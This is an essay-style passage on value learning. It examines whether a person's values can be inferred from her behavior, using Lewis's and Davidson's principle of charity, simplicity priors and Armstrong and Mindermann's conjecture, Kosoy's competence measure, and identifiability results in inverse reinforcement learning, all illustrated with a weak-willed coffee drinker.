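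### Charity

Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis argued that some of the assumptions we need to understand people are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. This view avoids appealing to either hidden facts or mere custom.

Davidson's problem, which he called radical interpretation, has two unknowns, like the problem of the planner and the reward function. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and have a true belief about emeralds, or she may mean blue and have a false one. Her words depend on both what she means and what she believes, so an interpreter who changes his account of one can compensate by changing his account of the other. In Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter has to work out both together. He does this by following a principle of charity, crediting the speaker with the beliefs and desires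 that make her behavior as intelligible as possible. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that Davidson's interpreter must use charity, because without it he would no longer be ascribing beliefs to anyone.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis gave his interpreter far more information than Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of each particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts the interpreter must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles for doing this, two of which bear directly on the coffee drinker. Under the principle of charity, Karl should mostly believe and desire what he ought to, and under the rationalization principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons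 for what he does.

The rationalization principle rules out the indifferent and anti-rational decompositions, since someone who wants nothing has no reason to make coffee and someone who wants to avoid it has a reason not to. But the principle can't distinguish the weak-willed decomposition from the sign-flipped one. If the drinker wants to give up coffee, she has a reason to abstain in the evening but none to drink it in the morning, and if she wants coffee at all hours, the reverse is true. Each decomposition makes sense of only half of what she does. The fully rational decomposition makes sense of all of it, so an interpreter using this principle alone should conclude that she has no weakness of will.

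To reach the intended decomposition, the interpreter needs to know which lapses are normal in people like her. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, since Karl is a member of a kind. Knowing what is normal for that kind helps an interpreter who already understands other people. But an interpreter who understands nobody yet would have to decompose other people's behavior too in order to learn which lapses are normal.

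Lewis's principle of charity would help here, but it contains the word "ought", so an interpreter can't apply it without some view of what people in Karl's position ought to want. In practice, the interpreter asks what he would want in Karl's place, and humans can do that for one another quite well. A machine built to learn human values from nothing would have no such view to start from. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that Lewis had built their normative assumption into the principle.

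A defender of charity has a good answer. If part of what "want" means is that people's wants mostly make sense of what they do, then the anti-rational decomposition uses the word to mean something else and is not a rival theory of what the drinker wants. The meaning of "want" would exclude that hypothesis, just as the meaning of "bachelor" excludes married bachelors, so it wouldn't matter that the likelihood ratio is 1.

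This rules out the most absurd rivals, but it has two limits. First, *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports. An interpreter may need charity, but it doesn't follow that charity makes his conclusions true. Astronomers need light from the stars, and there may still be things that give off no light. Second, the meaning of "want" is too loose to decide the cases that people actually argue about. Both circles of friends are speaking ordinary English and being charitable, and they still disagree about whether she goes wrong in the morning or the evening.

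Lewis thought that if two interpretations of Karl satisfied all of Lewis's principles perfectly but credited Karl with radically different desires, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He may be right, but if the missing principle came from what we think people ought to want, whoever found it would have made a choice about values and presented it as a fact about Karl.

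### If it is a decision

If there is no fact about what someone values, it is a mistake to call inference about values worse than science. Nobody says that history is worse than physics because historians can't find out what Hamlet ate, since there is no fact for them to find. Ana's and Ben's odds never change, but that isn't a failure of evidence if the odds aren't about anything. On this view, an observer who knows what the coffee drinker would do in every situation has nothing left to discover about her values, and has to decide what to count as her interest and what to count as her mistake.

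This view also changes what the regret theorem means. If no reward function is the true one, the theorem shows only that no plan can score well by every standard, which is hardly surprising. But the harm remains, because the coffee drinker still lies awake and shouts at the machine. People still have to judge whether it has treated her badly.

Reichenbach also replaced a discovery with a decision when he set universal forces to zero, but his decision had no practical consequences. Surveyors who chose differently would mark the same boundaries. A closer comparison is the age at which the law treats people as adults. No measurement could show that it is exactly eighteen. Evidence about how young people behave rules out three and sixty, but within some range a legislature has to choose. Its choice affects people's lives, and they can reasonably ask who was entitled to make it, a question that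 doesn't arise for the mass of the electron. If the coffee drinker's values are partly a matter of decision, it matters whether she, her doctor or a programmer decides.

The arguments for this view do not justify applying it to everything a person wants. Theorem 1 concerns only behavior, and concluding from it that there is no fact at all requires an assumption about the rest of the person that neither Quine nor Armstrong established. It is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether she dislikes her headaches, so an observer can be wrong about that, and the comparison with science still applies. It is much easier to believe that there is no fact about whether her enjoyment of the morning cup outweighs her wish to give it up, especially if her answer would depend on whom she talked to first. She may have to make up her mind before an observer can be right or wrong about it.

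## Whether simplicity can pick out the intended explanation

If there is a fact about what the coffee drinker wants, an observer needs some way to choose between decompositions that fit her behavior equally well. Scientists usually apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest theory that fits. Favoring simplicity also avoids the no-free-lunch theorems, because giving simple patterns a higher prior probability means no longer treating all histories as equally likely. The same method would identify a person's values if the simplest decomposition of her policy were also the intended one.

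Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this hope with two propositions and a conjecture. They prove the propositions, and most of the disagreement is about the conjecture.

### Simplicity in bits

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A number made of a million nines has a short description, because the program only needs an instruction to print 9 a million times. For a million digits from a lottery machine, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The usual way to turn length into prior odds is to halve the probability for every extra bit, meaning every extra zero or one in the program. A decomposition that takes ten bits more than another therefore starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable.

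Description length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended decomposition and every other decomposition takes a billion characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann list a few operations that any reasonable language should be able to express briefly:

- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy,
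- build a planner that outputs a given policy whatever the scores,
- build a reward function that awards a point for following a given policy,
- reverse a planner and a reward function together.

These are easy to program. A planner that takes the highest-scoring action, for instance, needs only a loop that checks each action and remembers the best so far. They call a language "c-reasonable" if using these operations to turn any decomposition into a degenerate or reversed one never adds more than c bits to its length. How small c has to be is a matter of judgment, and nobody has settled what makes a programming language reasonable in general.

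### What the propositions prove

In the three degenerate decompositions, the person is fully rational, fully anti-rational or indifferent. By Proposition 7, in a c-reasonable language, each is at most c bits longer than the shortest decomposition of the same policy.

To prove this, let (p, R) be the shortest decomposition, and let K be its length. Running p on R gives the policy π, and a few more short operations turn π into each of the degenerate decompositions. By the definition of c, none of these conversions adds more than c bits in total, so

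K(degenerate) ≤ K(shortest) + c.

The proof holds whether the shortest decomposition is a degenerate one, the intended one, or one nobody has thought of.

The intended decomposition and its sign-flipped version differ in length by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because flipping the sign of either one gives the other and adds at most c bits.

Whether the intended decomposition is shorter than the sign-flipped one may depend on the language used to write them. The sign-flipped one needs two extra minus signs when the problem is described in terms of rewards to maximize. But engineers often describe problems in terms of costs to minimize, and the sign-flipped decomposition might well be shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the lowest number and none for finding the highest.

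### The case for Conjecture 9

Neither proposition implies that the degenerate decompositions are shorter than the intended one. That requires Conjecture 9, which states that the length of the intended decomposition is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann give three informal arguments for the conjecture but don't try to prove it, because they have no formal definition of the intended decomposition. They think anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already.

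One reason the intended decomposition is complex is that people's errors are intricate. If the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay, a planner has to specify how large the effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from one person to another. Anyone who has the whole intended decomposition can calculate how far a person falls short of her own goals in every situation, so the decomposition must contain a great deal of numerical information. The same calculation is trivial for the degenerate decompositions, because a rational or indifferent person never falls short and an anti-rational one loses a point at every step. We tend to overlook this difference because judging other people comes easily to us, but many things that people do easily are very hard to program.

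Another argument is that judgments about rationality depend on who is judging. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior and found systematic differences. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their values. A decomposition that reflects one judge's view therefore seems to contain information about that judge that is not in the policy.

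The last argument is that nobody has found a simple method of inferring values from behavior, although people have thought about rationality for thousands of years. The most explicit attempt, revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it would sometimes imply that a person who failed at something wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this record as evidence for the conjecture but not proof.

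The argument from disagreement has a gap. It shows that any one decomposition needs extra bits, but a helper may be content with any of a large number. Suppose, to invent some figures, that thoughtful people would accept 2²⁰⁰ different decompositions of the coffee drinker's policy, and that each takes 1,200 bits. Each then has a prior weight of 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, and together they have

2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰,

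which is as much as a single decomposition of 1,000 bits. So choices between acceptable decompositions cost nothing overall. What remains costly is the information that separates acceptable decompositions from unacceptable ones. The coffee drinker's two circles of friends, who disagree about whether she goes wrong in the morning or the evening, would not accept each other's decompositions, so for them this information includes the very point in dispute.

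### The Occam sufficiency hypothesis

Kokotajlo, who had compared the theorem with the search for laws of nature, accepted that degenerate decompositions are always close to the shortest. But he pointed out that the intended decomposition might itself be the shortest way to generate the policy. He called this the Occam sufficiency hypothesis.

The planner in the indifferent decomposition outputs everything the coffee drinker would ever do, so its program must generate all that behavior. If the shortest way to do so is to work out what a weak-willed person with her wants would do, the program has to include her wants and her weakness of will, plus a few lines that relabel the result as a mere routine. The same goes for the reward function that gives her a point for doing whatever she does. Someone who tried programs in order of length would then reach the intended decomposition first.

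On this view, the length of the intended decomposition matters only in comparison with the length of the shortest program for the same behavior. Human error is intricate, but so is a person's behavior, since a brain with billions of connections produces it in a very varied world. Showing that the intended decomposition is long is therefore not enough, because the shortest program may be long too.

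Kokotajlo also denied that something containing more information than the policy must be longer than the policy. Every way of generating a policy, including the shortest, contains more information than the policy itself. He compared a long row of nines with the phrase "20 digits of 9s". The phrase can be shorter than the row even though it also contains the spelling of "digits".

Armstrong replied with a comparison to zipped files. Suppose two files are compressed as far as possible. The first unzips into a single picture, and the second into the same picture plus another, complicated one. If the added picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. The first picture stands for the policy, and the added picture for a full account of which acts are biases and how serious they are. The intended decomposition yields both pictures, but a degenerate one yields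 only the first.

Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If the shortest program for her behavior already computes it from her wants and errors, the second picture adds almost no complexity.

The falling ball shows how this could happen. A program can calculate the ball's positions after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds by increasing its speed by 10 meters per second every second. That program has already calculated the speeds, so it needs only a few more bits to print them. The ball's color is different, because calculating where the ball goes doesn't reveal that it is red. Kokotajlo's hypothesis implies that a person's biases are like the ball's speed, while Conjecture 9 implies that they are at least partly like its color.

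Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy. But he thought that anyone who believed in one had to give reasons for it, and that the failure to find one so far was evidence against it. This evidence is fairly weak, because short programs can be very hard to find. A page of encrypted text looks like random letters, but a short program, a key and a plain message may be enough to produce it. Failing to break the code for years would not show that no such program exists.

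The burden of proof depends on the claim. Armstrong and Mindermann assert in their title that the razor is insufficient. If they mean that the razor will yield a degenerate decomposition, they have to rule out Kokotajlo's hypothesis, and they haven't. But someone who proposes to build a machine that relies on the simplest decomposition needs evidence that the simplest one is right. Kokotajlo offered no such evidence and suspected that his own hypothesis was false.

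One of his reasons was that better theories of the brain would probably use new concepts. The shortest program for a person's behavior might then have many interacting parts, none of them labeled as a want or an error. People would have to debate which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thought this debate might depend on philosophical considerations. Another participant expected the same. He thought physics runs on simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions, but he would have been astonished to learn that a reward function in people's heads drives what they do.

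Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity seems to reveal what someone wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these facts, or he may want other people and himself to believe that he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and many of us would accept it for that reason. However, both explanations assume that people mostly act on their wants, and the example leaves out the still simpler explanation that the man wants to do exactly what he does. We can use simplicity to choose between wants here only after an assumption about planners has reduced the number of possible explanations.

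### How large the odds could be

The two columns below use invented program lengths to show how much depends on Conjecture 9. In both, the shortest program for the coffee drinker's policy takes about 1,000 bits. In the first column, that program is the intended decomposition. In the second, the intended decomposition is 500 bits longer.

| | If the intended decomposition is shortest | If Conjecture 9 is true |
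|---|---|---|
| Length of the intended decomposition | 1,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Length of the sign-flipped decomposition | 1,005 bits | 1,505 bits |
| Length of the fully rational decomposition | 1,010 bits | 1,010 bits |
| Prior odds, intended against sign-flipped | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Prior odds, intended against fully rational | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 2⁴⁹⁰ |

In the second column, the prior favors the fully rational decomposition by 2⁴⁹⁰ to 1, a number with 148 digits. Her behavior can't change these odds, so an observer who used this prior would be permanently certain that she never makes a mistake.

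The first column's odds of 32 to 1 are much better, but not good enough to rely on. They leave a chance of about 3% that the observer has everything she wants backwards, and no amount of watching her would reduce it. An observer could also reverse only her wants about coffee, or only her wants on weekday evenings. If 32 such variations each added five bits to the intended decomposition, together they would be just as probable.

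In a related argument, the participant who doubted that people have reward functions in their heads said that if N decompositions have about the right length, the chance that the right one is also the shortest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo replied that "similar" lengths are not the same length, because many of the rivals are modifications of one original, and describing a modification takes the original plus the change. This is a good reply if the intended decomposition is the original, but the count of 32 variations shows that even then a shortest decomposition need not be very probable.

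Two bits of extra information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate decompositions, so Armstrong worried more about others, almost as degenerate, that would still fit. Excluding those would take more information, and he thought that by the time someone had excluded them all, they would have written down the intended decomposition by hand.

### Twists in the laws of physics

Kokotajlo remarks that theories in any subject have versions with a twist that cancels out. Suppose the upside-down theory of the falling ball takes five more bits to describe than the ordinary one. The odds in favor of the ordinary theory are then 32 to 1, and no observation of a falling ball will raise those odds.

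Kokotajlo was right on this point and Armstrong was wrong. Occam's razor is no better at ruling out a physical theory with added changes that cancel exactly than it is at ruling out the sign-flipped decomposition. Physicists can accept this only because both theories predict the same motion for a falling object.

More data doesn't necessarily give physics an advantage, because a degenerate theory can shorten the record in the same way physicists do. One participant observed that a short list of factorials, such as 1, 2 and 6, is easier to write out than to calculate, but that a program is better for a long one. Likewise, the laws of nature should become much shorter than a bare list of events as the list grows. But a degenerate theory doesn't have to list the events. It can state, as a brute fact about the ball, that it will be 5t² meters down after t seconds. The degenerate theory then stays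 within a few bits of the physicists' theory however long the ball falls, as Proposition 7 would predict.

So physics has counterparts of both propositions, but it may not have a counterpart of Conjecture 9. Stating a law separately saves space because the same law applies at every moment, so a physicist doesn't have to describe each moment individually. Stating someone's wants separately could also save space. A single dislike of headaches may explain why the coffee drinker carries water, closes the curtains and refuses red wine. But a planner that turns her wants into actions also has to include all her lapses, and nobody knows whether the space saved is more than the space the planner takes up.

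It is also unclear why simplicity should lead to the truth at all. According to a well-known theorem in machine learning, a simple rule that classifies the available data correctly will probably classify new data correctly too. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), accepts the theorem but attributes the result to the small number of short programs, not to their simplicity. Because there are so few, it would be a great coincidence if a bad one fitted the data, and he argues that any other small collection of rules would work as well.

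To show this, Shalizi puts all possible rules in a numbered list and keeps only those whose number is m raised to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points. With 100 data points, there are 25 such rules, and most of them are extremely long. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.000027, of getting all 100 points right. If all 25 rules were wrong that often, the chance that at least one would fit all the data is at most 25 times this, or about 1 in 1,500. So if one of the rules does fit all the data, there is good reason to trust it, even though it is not simple.

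This matters for values because the theorem's guarantee is about future predictions, and all decompositions of a complete policy make the same correct predictions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the shortest. Using the razor here requires the stronger claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true even when no observation could distinguish them from their rivals. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth any better than choosing the one stated with the fewest letter e's.

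### The choice of language

The length of the shortest program that produces an object depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference in length is limited, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. This limit is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. As data accumulate, the choice of language matters less for forecasting, but not for choosing between decompositions of behavior.

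In the invented example, the fully rational decomposition is 490 bits shorter than the intended one. That is about 61 characters of ordinary text, far less than the length of a translator between two everyday programming languages, so a change of language could reverse the order. With real people, the gap might be millions of bits, too large for any ordinary change of language to matter, or it might be so small that the choice of language would decide which decomposition is shorter.

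Suppose a language had built-in words for temptation, habit and regret. In this language, the weak-willed account of the coffee drinker might be very short, and Conjecture 9 might be false. Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold, since the language could also express the simple operations behind them. But whoever chose the vocabulary would have made a normative assumption by deciding in advance which patterns of behavior count as lapses.

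Armstrong has suggested a practical version of this. He wrote that if a machine already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to look through a collection of psychology research and treat that research as roughly true. The instruction is short because the machine and the research already contain the rest of the information. The length of the missing assumption thus depends on how much the machine has already learned, but someone must still specify which parts of that knowledge to treat as authoritative.

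### Counting running time as well

Kokotajlo suspected that program length alone is the wrong measure of simplicity for a finite mind. He imagined a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve, simulate many other universes including ours, and write down in huge flaming letters everything a certain person would do. A very short program could then generate the person's policy by running that universe until the letters appeared and reading them. The program would be absurd as an account of the person, and it would take an extremely long time to run. He thought a measure that also penalized running time might work better.

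Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Let l(p) and l(R) be the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and let t be the number of steps it takes to run one on the other. The measures are, choosing the programs to make each as small as possible,

Kt = l(p) + l(R) + log t

KT = l(p) + l(R) + t.

These measures penalize the fully rational decomposition if its planner works in the obvious way, by scoring every possible action. Suppose the coffee drinker has 1,000 possible actions, and computing what she does takes a million steps. To score each action, the reward function has to compute what she does again and check whether the action matches. This takes a billion steps in total instead of a million. Kt rises by about 10 bits, which is tolerable, but KT rises by 999 million.

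The indifferent decomposition avoids this problem because its planner ignores the scores and works out her action only once. The fully rational decomposition can also avoid it if planners are allowed to read the reward function's program instead of only querying it for scores. Such a planner first checks whether the program has the form "award a point for whatever she does". If so, it runs her policy once and returns the result. If not, it searches through the actions as usual. It always gives the same answers as the slow planner. The sign-flipped decomposition avoids the problem without any such check, because finding the lowest score takes no longer than finding the highest.

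As with Proposition 7, this shows only that the degenerate decompositions remain close to the minimum. Kokotajlo's hypothesis could still be true for a measure that counts time, as he thought it might be. Such a measure would rule out the flaming letters, but the intended decomposition would still have to score better than every other fast program that produces the same behavior.

Other suggestions fail more quickly. Limiting only the reward function's length does not exclude the indifferent decomposition, where every score is zero, and limiting only the planner's length does not exclude the rational one, where the planner just collects points. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but it would still allow an explanation in which the coffee drinker follows a routine in half of all situations and collects points for obedience in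 the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this kind are motivated by a wish to avoid their result rather than by a principled view of planners and rewards.

### The most competent account

Kosoy's proposal adds a measure of intelligence to simplicity. In the 2016 discussion of the cooperative aliens, she suggested measuring how intelligently an agent behaves if it has a given utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. One could then look for the utility function that makes the agent score as most intelligent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she acknowledges that any policy is perfect by the standard of a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, but she still rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior can't reveal a utility function.

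A later version of her proposal deals with the perfect-by-definition problem by charging for length. Choose a policy at random, and let q be the probability that it does at least as well as the agent by the standard of a utility function U. If q is tiny, the agent is very good at getting what U rewards. The probability that U is the agent's real utility function is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / q,

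where K(U) is the length of U. In bits, U gets a credit of log₂(1/q) for the agent's competence and pays K(U) for its length.

The coffee drinker has four possible policies, since she can drink or abstain at each of two hours. If all four are equally likely, the credits are as follows.

| Account of what she wants | Policies that do at least as well as hers | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
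| The opposite of what she does | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| To give up coffee | 3 of 4 | 0.4 bits |
| Coffee at all hours | 3 of 4 | 0.4 bits |

The anti-rational and indifferent accounts get no credit, which is an improvement on using simplicity alone. But the account on which she wants to give up coffee ties with its sign-flipped version, because each makes her competent at one hour and incompetent at the other. Both rank below the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does, unless that account takes at least 1.6 bits more to describe.

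Over a whole life, people get what they want far more often than half the time, so the proposal can tell the intended utility function from its sign-flipped version, which simplicity can't do. Suppose someone makes 5,000 yes-or-no decisions, and her intended utility function takes 300 bits. If only one random policy in 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ does as well as hers on that function, the function scores 4,500 − 300 = 4,200. Almost any random policy does better than hers on the sign-flipped function, so that function earns almost no credit and scores about −300. The difference of about 4,500 bits breaks the tie that Proposition 8 left in place.

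The assumption that people are good at getting what they want breaks it. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, which uses a measure of this kind, states this assumption explicitly. It also assumes that people probably have fairly simple utility functions, though not that anyone has an explicit one in their head. The first assumption is a remarkably short normative assumption about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann had hoped for something like it, since they thought a few minimal assumptions might let an observer infer the rest.

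Under the same assumption, the account on which she never errs can also score well. In the example of 5,000 decisions, suppose that it takes 1,010 bits to describe a utility function that rewards doing exactly what she does. Only one random policy in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ matches hers, so this function scores 5,000 − 1,010 = 3,990 and loses to the intended one, which scores 4,200. But if she lapses more often, so that one random policy in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ does as well as she does by the intended utility function, that function scores only 3,700 and loses. A reader of the later proposal raised this objection, suggesting that if a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of her brain, the method might imply that she wants to act exactly as a copy of that brain would.

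The objection depends on how one chooses the random policies. If they come from random programs, with shorter programs more likely, then a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe turns up about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries rather than once in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. A utility function that rewards exactly what she does then gets about 1,000 bits for how rarely a random policy matches hers, minus 1,010 for its own description length, so it scores about −10. If one random policy in 2⁷⁰⁰ does as well as hers by the intended utility function, which takes 300 bits to describe, that function scores 700 − 300 = 400, which is much higher. So the method can work, but this depends on the choice of prior, which her behavior does not determine.

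A different difficulty came up in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A reader asked whether one could change a utility function in situations far from any the best policy leads to, and still have that policy be the best. The respondent conceded that one can, by giving the lowest score to everything that follows an action the agent never takes, and that a conjecture in the agenda was therefore false as stated. For example, if the coffee drinker never emigrates, her choices are just as competent if we suppose that every life abroad would be worthless to her. We could then choose between the two utility functions only by their length, and a machine that could help her emigrate would need to know which is right.

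Christiano agreed in 2016 that observing people was the way to begin, and that working backward from plans to goals might be a useful ingredient. But he doubted that the utility function with the highest intelligence score would be satisfactory. Kosoy proposed training a program on artificial agents with known utility functions and then applying it to humans. Christiano replied that humans would be far more complicated than the training examples and different in other ways, so the proposal relied on strong assumptions about how well the training would carry over. Another problem is that whoever builds the artificial agents decides how they fall short of their goals, and so determines what the program learns to treat as a mistake.

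### What would settle Conjecture 9

Anyone who has a decomposition can calculate the policy from it. By a standard result about description length, the intended decomposition is therefore as long as the policy plus the extra information needed to get from the shortest program for the policy to the decomposition, to within a small constant. Conjecture 9 amounts to the claim that the amount of extra information is large.

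A short program that took any person's policy and returned the intended decomposition would refute it. People could count the program's bits, but without a formal definition of the intended decomposition, they would have to check its answers by considered judgment. In a test based on Armstrong's own examples, the program would have to classify paying more because of the last digits of a social security number as a mistake, but not paying more for chocolate that tastes better. It would have to do this for biases its programmers had never heard of, without adjustments for each new case, because each adjustment would add to its length.

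Proving the conjecture is harder. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a number of bits such that the axioms can't prove that any particular object's shortest program is longer than that. The shortest program for a person's decomposition is probably far longer than this limit, so defenders of the conjecture can expect evidence at most. The conjecture would become more credible if every attempt at a general program kept needing a new clause for each bias that psychologists discovered, and less credible if a fixed set of clauses began to handle new biases correctly.

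Even if a program passed the test, another program only a few bits longer or shorter could return the reverse of each planner and reward function. Those answers would fit every person's behavior equally well.

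## What more choice data can settle, and on what assumptions

Scientists also need assumptions to interpret their data, so the fair question is how much an observer must assume before more choice data can settle what someone values.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have answered much of this question. They usually assume a planner, which they call a behavioral model, and then ask which reward functions fit the observed behavior. In 1964, before the field had its name, Rudolf Kalman asked whether watching an optimal controller could reveal which cost function it was minimizing.

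### When the observer knows the planner

Suppose the coffee drinker always does what is best for her, and her neighbor knows it. She chooses espresso over tea and tea over water. From this he can infer how she ranks the drinks, but not how far apart they are in value. He can set water at 0 and espresso at 1, since the scale is arbitrary, but tea could be anywhere in between.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how to find what tea is worth to her on a scale where water is 0 and espresso is 1. The neighbor offers her a choice between tea and a ticket that gives her espresso with probability 1/2 and water otherwise. If she keeps the tea, it is worth at least 1/2 to her. He then offers a ticket with a 3/4 chance of espresso, and if she takes it, tea is worth at most 3/4. Each offer halves the remaining range, so ten offers determine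 tea's value to within about a thousandth.

The method remains fast with many outcomes, because one experiment can include a choice about each of them. With 100 outcomes, seven rounds of paired comparisons find the best and another seven find the worst. Ten rounds of tickets then place all the others, for a total of 24 experiments.

Few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also considered one who can only put up walls in a maze. An animal that always takes the shortest route to a corner may want only what is in that corner, or it may also like something it passes on the way. New walls can separate the two places. In their example, the animal settles for the nearer, lesser prize when that prize is at most four steps away and the better one is at least eleven, which shows roughly how the prizes compare.

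They also ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 points to the animal, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of the many methods they tried still misjudged some square by more than 5 points. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective. This is ordinary underdetermination, which more data can reduce, just as another measurement can help decide between a line and a parabola that fit the same points.

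But no number of mazes can rule out that the animal wants nothing, because if it wanted nothing, every route would be equally good to it. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only when the animal does want something.

### Two blends of coffee

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so many researchers assume a planner that makes random errors. This planner can take any action but is more likely to take better ones. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(Q/λ), where λ measures the randomness and Q is the action's immediate score plus the discounted value of everything that follows.

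For this planner, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy in a single environment. They are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and γ is the weight given to the next step. The function v, the value of being in each state, can be anything. A count explains why. With 100 states and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 scores. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers open, one for each state.

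A small case shows how serious this is. Suppose coffee gives the drinker a pleasure of c in the morning and a headache of badness h half a day later. A morning without coffee and an afternoon without a headache both score 0, λ is 1, and each half-day of delay halves the weight she gives to an outcome. The logarithm of her odds of having coffee is then c − h/2. If she has it on 73% of mornings, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and their logarithm is 1, so

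c − h/2 = 1.

Perhaps c is 1 and h is 0, and coffee does her no harm, or c is 3 and h is 4, and each cup does her more harm than good. We can't tell which is true by watching her drink the same coffee for another thousand mornings.

Now her café introduces a blend that delays the headache until a full day after the cup. It therefore gets a weight of 1/4, and she has this blend on 80% of mornings. The logarithm of these odds is about 1.4, so

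c − h/4 = 1.4.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h = 1.6, and so c = 1.8, which means the cup is just barely worth the headache.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. If an observer sees the policies of two agents that share a reward function but have different discount rates or act in sufficiently different environments, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant. The second policy lets the observer separate the agents' immediate reward from the reward they expect later.

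They warn that the equations can be sensitive to small errors, and those in the coffee example are. A neighbor who counted 82% instead of 80% would estimate her headache at 2.1 and her pleasure at 2.0, and would conclude that she should give up coffee. But he can correct this by counting for longer.

More recent work has refined these results but still needs a planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the limit for a single environment as a property of the model that no better estimation method can avoid, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general states and actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently varied environments carries over to new ones, even when the original environments don't identify it completely. *Learning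 Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers several players at once, but it still assumes that some of them play approximately optimally, and it recovers a reward that preserves their strategic behavior rather than the exact reward.

### When the observer knows only part of the planner

The neighbor's calculation assumed exponential discounting, with each half-day of delay halving the weight of a headache. Psychologists have found that people often discount delayed outcomes differently. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern. In one version, an outcome d half-days away gets a weight of 1/(1 + d), so the headache gets 1/2 with the ordinary blend and 1/3 with the slow one.

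The same two counts of cups then lead to different wants. The equations become c − h/2 = 1 and c − h/3 = 1.4, which give h = 2.4 and c = 2.2.

| Assumed planner | Pleasure of the coffee | Badness of the headache | Pleasure minus headache | Predicted mornings with a headache-free blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, prefers high scores | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Hyperbolic discounting, prefers high scores | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 90% |
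| Exponential discounting, prefers low scores | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 86% |

On the hyperbolic account, the coffee isn't worth the headache, and she drinks it only because the headache comes later. But the two accounts predict different behavior if the café sells a blend that causes no headache. She would drink it on about 860 of the next 1,000 mornings on the exponential account and on about 900 on the hyperbolic one. So in this case choice data can test the shape of her impatience, which is part of her planner.

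The third row reverses the signs in the first, so she dislikes coffee, enjoys headaches and tends to choose whatever scores lowest. It also predicts 86% for the headache-free blend, and its predictions will match the first row's for any other blend.

A helper who relies on the fourth column also assumes that her impatience is an error. The column subtracts the whole headache from the pleasure, although she gives a later headache less weight when she chooses. If she simply cares less about how she feels tomorrow, the helper should discount the headache as she does, and the coffee is worth it even on the hyperbolic account. New blends can show how much less weight she gives to tomorrow, but not whether she is wrong to do so.

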